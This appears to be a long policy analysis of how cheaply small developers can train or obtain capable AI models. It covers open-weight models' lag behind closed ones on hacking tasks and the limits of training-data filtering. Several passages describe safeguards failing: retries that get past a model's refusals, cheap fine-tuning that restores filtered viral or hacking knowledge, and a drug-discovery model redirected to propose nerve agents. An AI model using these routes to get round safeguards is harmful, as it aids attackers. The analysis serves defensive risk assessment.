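That is a huge fall, but much smaller than the eight-month rule predicts. Seven years contain 10.5 halvings, which would cut the operations needed by a factor of about 1,450. If chips also improve 1.4-fold a year per dollar, as Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assume, that adds another factor of ten, and GPT-2 should now cost less than $3.

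On the same assumption about hardware, better methods account for only about 57-fold of the saving, or 1.8-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 to better algorithms. This estimate seems too high if the whole saving, including hardware, is about 600-fold.

Recent progress on very small models has been faster. In a public contest, programmers compete to train a model of 124 million parameters, the size of the first version of GPT-2 that OpenAI released, to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. According to METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026, a 31-fold speed-up. That is more than sixfold a year. But the contestants tune their code for one small model and one target, and METR cautions that training at 100 billion parameters or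 more probably looks very different.

The fall in the cost of training GPT-2, from $43,000 to $73, is weaker evidence about barriers to misuse than it seems. The original cost was already well within the budget of a small developer, who could have trained a copy in 2019 with the right data and skills. By the time the cost reached $73, anyone could download far better models for free, so being able to train GPT-2 cheaply adds almost no risk.

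### The argument that small budgets catch up

The discussion so far assumes that the large developer's advantage, k, is fixed, but the leading labs have increased their spending very quickly. In *Meek Models*, Gundlach and colleagues argue that small developers eventually get closer to the leading labs despite this growth, at least when measured by loss.

They compare a developer who spends $1,000 on every training run with a leader who starts at $1,000 and keeps spending more. Their yearly growth rates are:

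- 1.4-fold for operations per dollar, which both developers share;
- 2.8-fold for better algorithms, which both also share;
- 3.57-fold for the leader's spending.

The small developer's effective computing power therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, and the leader's 14-fold. Putting these into the scaling law gives the gap after t years:

gap = A·(3.9^t·C0)^(−α) − A·(14^t·C0)^(−α)

Both developers start with the same computing power, C0, which is about 10^20 operations, so the gap is zero at first. It grows while the leader's extra computing power still brings large improvements, then shrinks because the leader is approaching the irreducible loss while the small developer is still improving. With these constants, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and close to 0.01 after 20.

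By year ten the leader is spending about $340 million on a training run, which is realistic. By year 20 it would be spending more than $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, so the growth has to slow long before then. This doesn't weaken the argument much, because when Gundlach and colleagues modeled growth stalling after five years, they found little effect on the gap.

The date of the peak depends on when the small developer's budget was last enough to lead the field. Pilz and colleagues put that in 2017 for a budget of $1,000. On the same spending trend, $1 million was a leading budget in about 2022, and the gap between a $1 million developer and the leaders would be at its peak now. But $1 million probably stopped being a leading budget earlier, since GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, by an estimate they cite. With the lower 2020 exponent, however, the gap takes about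 ten years to peak.

As long as the leader keeps raising its spending, the small developer falls further behind in time, even as the gap in loss shrinks. At these rates the small developer needs 1.9 years to make the progress that the leader makes in one. It matches the leader's year-five model after almost ten years, and the year-ten model after 19. This delay matters more than the difference in loss to someone trying to train a model with a particular dangerous capability.

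Gundlach and colleagues also model users who run AI models but don't train them, and who have a fixed budget per token. These users catch up much sooner, because the size of model they can afford grows about ninefold a year. A model ten times larger corresponds to about 100 times more training compute, so falling running costs give these users access to models trained with far more compute. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic questions, the gap between the best model available for $0.50 to $1 per million tokens and the best model at any price has narrowed. These findings are relevant to harm from models used without modification.

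The evidence on training is weaker. When the researchers compared models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing, but they call the data inconclusive.

More recent data shows other models moving closer to the leader. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) used ratings from LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53 per cent, over the 20th by 61 per cent and over the 50th by 66 per cent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. But many of the ranked models come from well-funded companies, so these figures are weak evidence of what a developer can train for $1 million. The gaps may also have shrunk partly because voters find it harder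 to tell two answers apart once both are good.

Gundlach and colleagues assume that every model learns to predict the same fixed body of human text. Models now also learn by reinforcement or from data generated by other models, and may acquire skills that human text doesn't contain. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether the gap closes for models trained in these ways.

### Whether a small gap in loss is a small gap in ability

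In July 2026 the same research group published a major qualification. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small developer can close the gap with the leaders on one measure of an ability while falling ever further behind on another.

They call a measure "meek" if the gap on it between two developers eventually goes to zero, even when one developer's computing power grows exponentially and the other's grows faster than that. Otherwise, the measure is "mighty". Any measure with an upper limit, such as a score out of 100, is meek because both developers end up near the limit. Given some mild conditions on its shape, a measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C. Raising C from 10^23 to 10^26 operations increases log log C by only about 3 per cent. Most unlimited measures that people care about grow faster than log log C,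 so they are mighty.

Long tasks show why this matters. Suppose a task has n steps, the model fails at each with probability ε, and one failure ruins the whole task. The longest task it completes with probability q is:

n ≈ −ln(q)/ε

A model that fails at 1 per cent of steps has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. One that fails at 0.5 per cent has an even chance at 138 steps, so a difference of half a percentage point per step doubles the length of task a model can handle. On tasks like these, the relative ability of two models depends on the ratio of their error rates, which does not shrink while the leading developer keeps its advantage in computing power.

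Fogelson and colleagues apply this to METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that a model completes half the time. They start both developers at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, and assume that the leader's horizon doubles every seven months. The other developer keeps a fixed budget and moves along the same path at 55 per cent of the speed. Their constants give:

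| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's time horizon | Fixed-budget time horizon | Leader's success on a one-hour task | Fixed-budget success on a one-hour task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 38 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | over 99.9% | 97% |

The gap almost disappears on one-hour tasks, but measured in task length it grows from about 35 hours to roughly seven years of full-time work. Fogelson and colleagues describe these curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts. Their fixed budget is also large, since it equals the cost of GPT-4, which Pilz and colleagues put at up to $100 million. A developer with $1 million would start well behind it.

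The right measure depends on the harm. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that some dangerous capabilities have a threshold. Once a model can reliably help someone reproduce a software vulnerability, automate a phishing campaign or get a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, further improvement may add little. To do this kind of harm, a small developer only has to reach a fixed level of capability, and falling compute needs will eventually bring that level within its budget, even if the leading developers are far ahead by then.

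Other harms depend on how the attacker's ability compares with the defender's. An attacker may need to hit more targets, exploit a flaw before the owner repairs it, or adapt to someone actively defending a network. A fixed level of ability then becomes less useful as defenders improve, and a lab's continuing lead can protect people if defenders get to use its models. The same hacking skill can fall into either group, since it may be enough to break into a server that nobody has updated for years but useless against a bank.

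So even if the losses of different models converge, I would not infer that the dangers they pose will converge too. But a growing lead at the frontier is little comfort where a harm requires only a certain level of capability, because developers behind the frontier may still reach it.

### Efficiency gains that need scale

The convergence argument also assumes that better algorithms help small and large developers equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. The improvements they tested gave a combined efficiency gain of less than tenfold at small scale. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested brought the total to about 76-fold, whereas Ho and colleagues' estimates imply a 22,000-fold gain between 2012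 and 2023.

Most of the missing gain appears only in larger runs. The biggest single improvement was the move from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer, which compares all the tokens in a passage and underlies almost all current language models. In the smallest comparison, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach the same loss. The advantage grew to about 77-fold at the scale of leading models in 2017 and 352-fold at 2023 scale. At 2023 scale, a better rule for dividing computing power between model size and data multiplied the gain by another 3.7. The remaining improvements brought the total to about 3,360-fold, of which the transformer and the better rule made up 88 per cent on a logarithmic scale.

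The large-scale figures are extrapolations from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters, and the 2023 runs were many thousands of times larger. The result is also sensitive to how well the LSTM would have scaled, which few people have studied. Still, it could help explain why GPT-2, a small model by current standards, has become cheaper to train more slowly than the eight-month rule predicts, although the contest to train its smallest version provides evidence to the contrary.

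This reply matters more for hobbyists than for a team with $1 million. Gundlach and colleagues put 2023 scale at 1.3×10^22 operations, which cost about $25,000 to rent in October 2026. A developer with $1 million can afford 40 times that, so it can use nearly all the gains they measured. It would miss only improvements that help at still larger scales, and would struggle to discover them, because a method that greatly improves a very large run may show little benefit in a small one.

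The disadvantage applies when a small developer trains a general model from scratch. A small developer who fine-tunes an open-weight model benefits from the computing power already used to train it.

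## How far freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones

A small developer who trains from scratch may have to wait years to match a frontier model, but can download an equivalent much sooner. In most measurements from 2026, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by two to seven months.

### How to measure the lag

The usual method takes an open-weight model's score, finds the first closed model that reached it, and subtracts the dates:

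lag = D − T

- D is the day the open-weight model's weights became public.
- T is the first day on which the public could use a closed model with at least the same score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 64 days. Claude Fable 5.1 reached its score on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same score, on 4 November. The scores come from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* describes as an item response theory estimate. This method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so models evaluated on different tests can be placed on one scale.

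By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on its release in December 2026.

An open-weight model's lag is smallest on the day it is released and grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had reached 93 days. The method can measure how long open-weight models take to catch up with a closed model only after one of them matches its score. None had yet matched Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model on that date, which scored 368 against Kimi's 337.

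### One model, several lags

The estimated lag can double depending on the test. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports tests of the model by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives the model's lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a general measure.

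| Source | Ability tested | Closed model with a similar score | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | General | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | General | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |

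Z.AI's own, more favourable estimate placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and the newer Opus 4.8. CAISI checked this with PortBench, a private test it built, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, so on that test it was more than four months behind. It scored 41.7 per cent, against 60.7 for Opus 4.8 and 78 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On GPQA Diamond, the public science test, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4, Opus 4.8 scored 90.9 and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5.

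Developers can train towards a public test, either deliberately or by accidentally including its questions in the training data, and this probably explains part of the difference. But GPQA Diamond has also become too easy to show much of a gap, because every good model scores above 90 per cent. ExploitBench is also public but much harder. Models must turn known flaws in the engine behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, so a public test can still show a wide gap if it is difficult enough.

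A broader comparison found a similar pattern. Across 17 benchmarks in spring 2026, open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Testing methods may explain some of that difference. To keep private questions away from a model's developer, testers often use an outside host, and a badly configured host can lower the model's scores. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checked the setup by reproducing Z.AI's published results on two tests.

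### Estimates of the general lag

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It averaged over time because a lag based on one release depends heavily on which release is chosen.

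"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch AI recalculated the scores from many random resamples of the benchmark results, and the open-weight model had to win in only 5 per cent of them to meet it. The lag rises to six months if the open-weight model's score has to be strictly higher.

The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. It averaged 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that speed:

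8 points ÷ 14 points per year ≈ 0.57 years ≈ 7 months

Epoch AI's earlier average lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months under the generous standard, so it seems to have grown slightly.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar lag of 4.4 months, based on METR's time horizons. It also estimates that the length of tasks open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. That is hard to reconcile with the longer lag Epoch AI reports for 2026. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also campaigns for open models. Its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

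Some estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *On Kimi K3*, a commentary from July 2026, puts Kimi K3 at least four months behind and probably six, whereas Raschka's method gives 95 days. The commentary argues that the model does better on benchmarks than in practical use, partly because Moonshot reported its scores at maximum effort, which usually takes many more tokens than rival models use.

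### The lag in hacking ability

General indexes can fail to measure the ability that matters for a particular harm. AISI measured hacking directly, with 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, and eight usually need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

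AISI also built simulated company networks for the models to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled, and got about as far as Opus 4.5 overall. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

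AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few networks. A model with enough hacking skill may also stall because it loses track of a long plan. The networks had no active defenders, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

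Taken together, the tests put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, an attempt on a simulated network using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For $1,000, a user could make 11 attempts with either Claude model, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far on each attempt, so its price advantage is smaller for a given result. It is fairer to compare each pair of models on the short tasks that both solved every time. On those, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

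More recent tests do not show that the lag has continued to shrink. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.AI's newer GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026, with a score that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. These tests differ from AISI's, so the result is not good evidence that the lag has grown either.

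The gap can look small when a test gives credit for partial success. In November 2026, Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reported an experiment by the testing company Vals with two simulated corporate networks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which is available only to approved users, met about 81 per cent of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model met 73 per cent. In the harder network, where the attacker has to break into one company to reach another, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. An attacker who meets two-thirds of the objectives might still gain nothing. But DeepSeek's attempts cost $2 to $3 each, against $17 to $46 for OpenAI's, so an attacker could afford to try many more times.

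### Models that fit on small hardware

Most of the models with these short lags are too big for a home computer. In 2025, Epoch AI put the lag at up to a year for models that fit on a gaming graphics card. Mozilla's September 2026 report measures the gap in points on Artificial Analysis's index, where the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. According to Tom's Hardware, the best that fits on one server was 10 points behind, and the best that fits on one chip was 23 points behind.

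"One chip" here can mean an expensive data-centre chip. Inkling-Small, Tom's Hardware's example of a model that fits on one, needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory, several times what a gaming card has. Someone with only a gaming card would probably be even further behind. This extra delay mainly affects people who can't afford to rent servers or who want to keep everything on their own machine.

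### Time to prepare

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Once a closed model shows a new hacking ability, defenders have until an open-weight model matches it to fix the weaknesses it could exploit. After that, attackers can use the ability without the original developer's safeguards, and the open-weight model's own safeguards may do little to stop them.

GLM-5.2 refused harmful requests inconsistently even before anyone modified its weights. CAISI found that it refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, although CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but a few retries got past the refusals.

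The lag is a difference in capability and doesn't account for safeguards against misuse. CAISI tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, but the versions sold to the public have them on. An attacker may therefore get more help from an open-weight model that is six months behind than from a better closed model that blocks the request.

How much time defenders really have depends on when they start:

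preparation time = lag + early access − delay in acting

Suppose freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four months, a lab gives defenders its model two months before public release, and they take three months to start repairs. They then have three months to finish before a downloadable model catches up.

Labs often have stronger models than the ones they sell. Raschka and Epoch AI both note that their methods miss these models, so the true lag behind the labs' best work is probably longer. That longer lead helps defenders only if a lab gives them early access to the model or shares what it has learned from it. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to 13 large American firms in April 2026. According to a post reproduced by Mediafax, a study found that these firms' disclosures of software flaws then rose by about 120 per cent measured against Chinese technology firms, but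 by only about 40 per cent measured against large non-Chinese firms. The study counted disclosures, but users are safer only after someone fixes the flaw and they install the update.

Some defenders may not be able to make good use of the few months before open models catch up. Papadatos, the head of SaferAI, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. That is good reason to doubt that a few months are enough for everyone, but less reason to think they are useless, since a cloud provider or browser maker can fix a flaw for millions of customers at once.

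### Whether the next lag will be similar

Past lags on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index range from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024. Less than a month after V3, DeepSeek released R1, which Raschka measured as 130 days (about four months) behind. Raschka uses a different index, but a defender who had planned around V3's lag would have expected far more time.

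The same lag in months can leave defenders facing a much larger jump in ability when the frontier advances faster. *On Kimi K3* remarks that the lag is now fewer months but "the months are denser". At 14 points a year, the frontier gains 4.7 points on Epoch AI's index in four months. At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI finds for models without step-by-step reasoning, it would gain only 2.

AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent on ExploitBench, nearly three times GLM-5.2's score. Epoch AI's October result doesn't settle this either, because a lag of six to seven months goes back to March or April, around the time of those jumps.

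Developers' release decisions can also change the lag. If DeepSeek strictly applies its new release rule for models that reach the closed frontier, it could make its strongest models downloadable long after building them, or never. Other developers could still release theirs sooner.

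## How capability depends on data

The scaling law assumes that a developer never runs out of suitable data, which is nearly true for general text. FineWeb, a free collection of web pages that Hugging Face published in 2024, contains about 15 trillion tokens, more than a $1 million training run on a 7-billion-parameter model would use.

Other kinds of data are much scarcer. Web text contains no measurements of a mutated protein that nobody has made, so someone has to make the protein in a laboratory and measure how it behaves. Accurate data on dangerous subjects is even scarcer, because few people can produce it and those who can often don't share it. A small team can rent more chips within minutes, but may need months of laboratory work to produce missing measurements. Specialised models are therefore often limited more by data than by computing power.

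### Models of proteins and molecules

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write each kind of amino acid as a letter. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings. The developer hides some of the letters and the model predicts them from the rest, which teaches it which combinations occur in real proteins. Researchers can then change one letter and use the model's probabilities to estimate roughly whether the protein still works.

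Chemical models often use strings too, but these strings describe a molecule's atoms and bonds. Some models predict a property, such as whether the molecule dissolves in water or is toxic. Others, called generators, propose new molecules that may have the properties a chemist wants.

Like AlphaFold, these models take very little computing power to train. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of five sizes on about 315 billion tokens each, using the design of ESM-2, an earlier family from Meta. The six-operations rule and the October 2026 chip price give these rough costs:

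| Parameters | Operations | H100-hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 million | 1.5×10^19 | 11 | $29 |
| 150 million | 2.8×10^20 | 200 | $540 |
| 650 million | 1.2×10^21 | 850 | $2,300 |
| 3 billion | 5.7×10^21 | 3,900 | $10,800 |

Training even the largest of these models took only about 1/18,000 of the 10^26 operations set as the threshold in the US export rule. Real projects cost more than that count suggests, because researchers train many versions and small models often use the chips less efficiently, but a university group can still afford them. The group can also download the protein sequences and copy a published design, and it is more likely than a software start-up to employ someone who understands the biology.

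Sequences are plentiful, but there are few measurements of what proteins do. Maiwald and colleagues checked their models' predictions about mutations against 217 sets of laboratory measurements, each recording how well many variants of a protein performed. Only 31 of the sets covered viral proteins.

Their experiment also tested whether computing power can make up for missing data. They trained some models without any viral proteins, then scored how well each model ranked the effects of mutations, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Increasing model size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the score on viral proteins by 0.196 for models trained on the full data and by 0.071 for models trained without viral data. The second gain is 36 per cent of the first, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 60. On non-viral proteins, the models trained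 without viral data gained 99 per cent as much as those trained on the full data.

Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The largest model ranked mutations in influenza's family almost as well without viral data as with it. Models trained on the full data had predicted retrovirus sequences better than those of other viruses, so they had more accuracy to lose on retroviruses when the viral data was removed.

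### The 2022 drug-discovery case

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example of a small team redirecting a narrow model. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, had a model that proposed new medicines. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons risks, its researchers used the model to look for toxic compounds instead. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that the company's software predicted would be highly toxic. They included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, although the training data had not included these nerve agents.

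The company didn't need a large computing cluster or secret data. Drug developers measure toxicity to avoid it, and many of those measurements are public, so someone looking for toxic compounds can use them too.

The researchers did not make any of the molecules or check whether anyone could. Some of the generator's predictions were right, since it rediscovered real weapons, but nobody knows how many of the new molecules would be as toxic as the software estimated. An attacker would still face the harder steps of making them, which require ingredients that governments partly control, equipment and a skilled chemist. VX itself has been public knowledge for decades, so proposing it again gives an attacker almost nothing. The experiment showed that a small team could now find candidates at little expense if it already had a generator and people who understood it.

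### How data filtering works

If capability depends on data, a developer can try to keep a model from learning something dangerous by removing that material before training. This is data filtering, and for text it usually goes as follows:

1. The developer decides which knowledge to keep out and collects examples of documents that contain it.
2. A quick keyword search passes most documents straight away.
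3. A classifier, which is a small model that sorts text, reads the remaining documents and scores how likely each is to be hazardous.
4. The developer drops documents that score above a chosen threshold and usually adds harmless ones to replace them.
5. The developer trains the model from scratch on what is left.
6. Testers check what the model doesn't know, whether its other abilities have suffered, and how easily someone can teach it the missing material.

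The threshold in step 4 involves a trade-off between two measures:

recall = hazardous documents removed ÷ all hazardous documents

precision = hazardous documents removed ÷ all documents removed

Suppose 1,000 of a million training documents are hazardous, and a filter removes 5,000 documents, including 950 of the hazardous ones. The filter catches 95 per cent of the hazardous documents (its recall), but only 19 per cent of the documents it removes are hazardous (its precision). The model loses 4,050 harmless documents, many of them probably about ordinary biology, and is still trained on 50 hazardous ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that a developer may not discover that the filter's threshold was wrong until the end of a long training run.

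Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents eases the trade-off. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested both methods in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After token filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. After document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30. Both methods had a larger effect on bigger models.

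### The *Deep Ignorance* experiments

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering the training data could keep an open-weight model ignorant even after someone tampered with it. It also used a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, in this case the fairly harmless biology related to weapons that is covered by WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered data. To filter the data for the others, another language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject being filtered out, and a search flagged the roughly 8 per cent of training documents that contained two or more of those terms. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents. A milder one used a classifier to keep the harmless ones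 in the last 50 billion tokens of training. The classifier needed less than 1 per cent as many operations as training did.

Multiple-choice tests can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46 per cent, while random guessing scores 25. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

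The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text about the missing subject. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, but the filtered models resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not weaken the filtered models either, though it quickly undid a safeguard the researchers had added to another model after training.

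Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a 10,000-step fine-tuning attack takes about ten hours on an H200 chip and costs $50, which any small developer could pay. The data is more expensive. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for the WMDP datasets and questions, more than 4,000 times the price of the computing. That comparison overstates the expense that filtering adds for an attacker, since the WMDP project covered more than biology and an attacker wouldn't need test questions. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good fine-tuning data might cost tens of thousands of dollars, and that hazardous data could be much harder to put together than the stand-in data they used.

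Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it later. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract before answering. A second safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics, and it blocked these answers. But no combination of safeguards worked against fine-tuning and supplied text together.

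A person who can find the right passage can often read it without the model's help, so this weakness matters less than it first appears to. It matters more if the model can combine many passages or explain them to someone who could not follow them alone. For a closed model, the same property is useful, because the developer could give trusted scientists a version connected to a library of sensitive papers and give everyone else a version without that access.

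Later work has made relearning slower. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and repeatedly adjusted the weights during the main training to make the model worse at predicting such text. Compared with filtering alone, an attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to restore a 1-billion-parameter model's performance. If the missing data is expensive, that increase could put relearning out of a small team's reach.

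### When the missing data is public

Filtering protects much less when an attacker can download the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their protein models on the viral sequences they had removed, and this restored almost all of the lost performance. Larger models cost more to restore, but the largest one tested took only 12 to 20 hours on one H100, or at most $79 at their price of $4 an hour. The fine-tuning used less than half a per cent of the computing power used to train that model.

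This is a problem for existing models. Evo 2, a whole-genome model, and ESM3-open, a protein model, both have open weights, and their developers left viral data out of the training data as a safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues mention an earlier study in which fine-tuning Evo 2 on viral data improved some abilities that could be misused.

Filtering training data may stop people who don't know how to fine-tune a model and judge its output. For a small team with those skills, the $80 cost of restoring the model's predictions is no obstacle, though the team would still have to produce a working virus.

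### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is harder to filter because it overlaps with programming, one of the main things people buy AI models for. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) uses coding as its example of a conflict between safety and usefulness. In October 2026, Moonshot published a rare measurement of how much filtering can achieve here.

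As Moonshot trained Kimi K3 further to produce K3.1 Pro, it noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced the improvement to security material in the later training text and security exercises in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to release but kept the general programming tasks.

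Moonshot then compared the two versions on its own test. The model gets a program's source code, a short hint and three attempts to turn a recently disclosed flaw into a working attack. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security data | 90.5% |
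| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The new training added 57.2 points to Kimi K3's score, and removing the security data took away only 9.5 of them, or a sixth. The effect looks larger in the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent. The scores also understate the difference because a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the scores would correspond to about 54 and 42 per cent per attempt, though this is only a rough guide because tasks vary in difficulty. Either way, the released model is far better at hacking than Kimi K3.

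Several things probably kept the effect small. Moonshot did not retrain Kimi K3 from scratch, so K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. Writing an attack also draws on general programming skills, such as reading unfamiliar code, finding out why a program crashes and trying again after a failure, and Moonshot deliberately kept teaching these. The test also supplied the code and a hint, so the model didn't have to remember much. *Deep Ignorance* similarly found that filtered models did well when given the relevant text.

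This fits the wider pattern described in *Open Technical Problems*: filtering training data works best on whole fields of science and less well on narrow topics or general habits, such as writing offensive text. The details of each filter also seem to matter, since one attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss models had little effect.

Moonshot had the modest aim of not letting its open weights "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to a company statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company says the released model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. By its figures, the model is also behind DeepSeek's open-weight model, but would have beaten it without the filtering. So the filtering probably limited what the release added, though it still left attackers a capable tool. A team trying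 to restore the missing ability could look for training material in published security research, but fine-tuning a model this large would cost far more than restoring a protein model.

### Restricting the data itself

Filtering data out of one model's training set doesn't stop anyone from training another model on it. Some scientists therefore want to control who can obtain the most hazardous biological data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a proposal in the journal *Science*, would sort biological data into five levels and leave most of it open. The strictest controls would apply to new data that links a pathogen's genes to dangerous traits, such as the ability to spread easily.

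The emphasis on new data makes sense because virus sequences that anyone could download for years can't be recalled, just as released model weights can't. New measurements come from fewer laboratories, and a small developer without access to those measurements would have to repeat the experiments.

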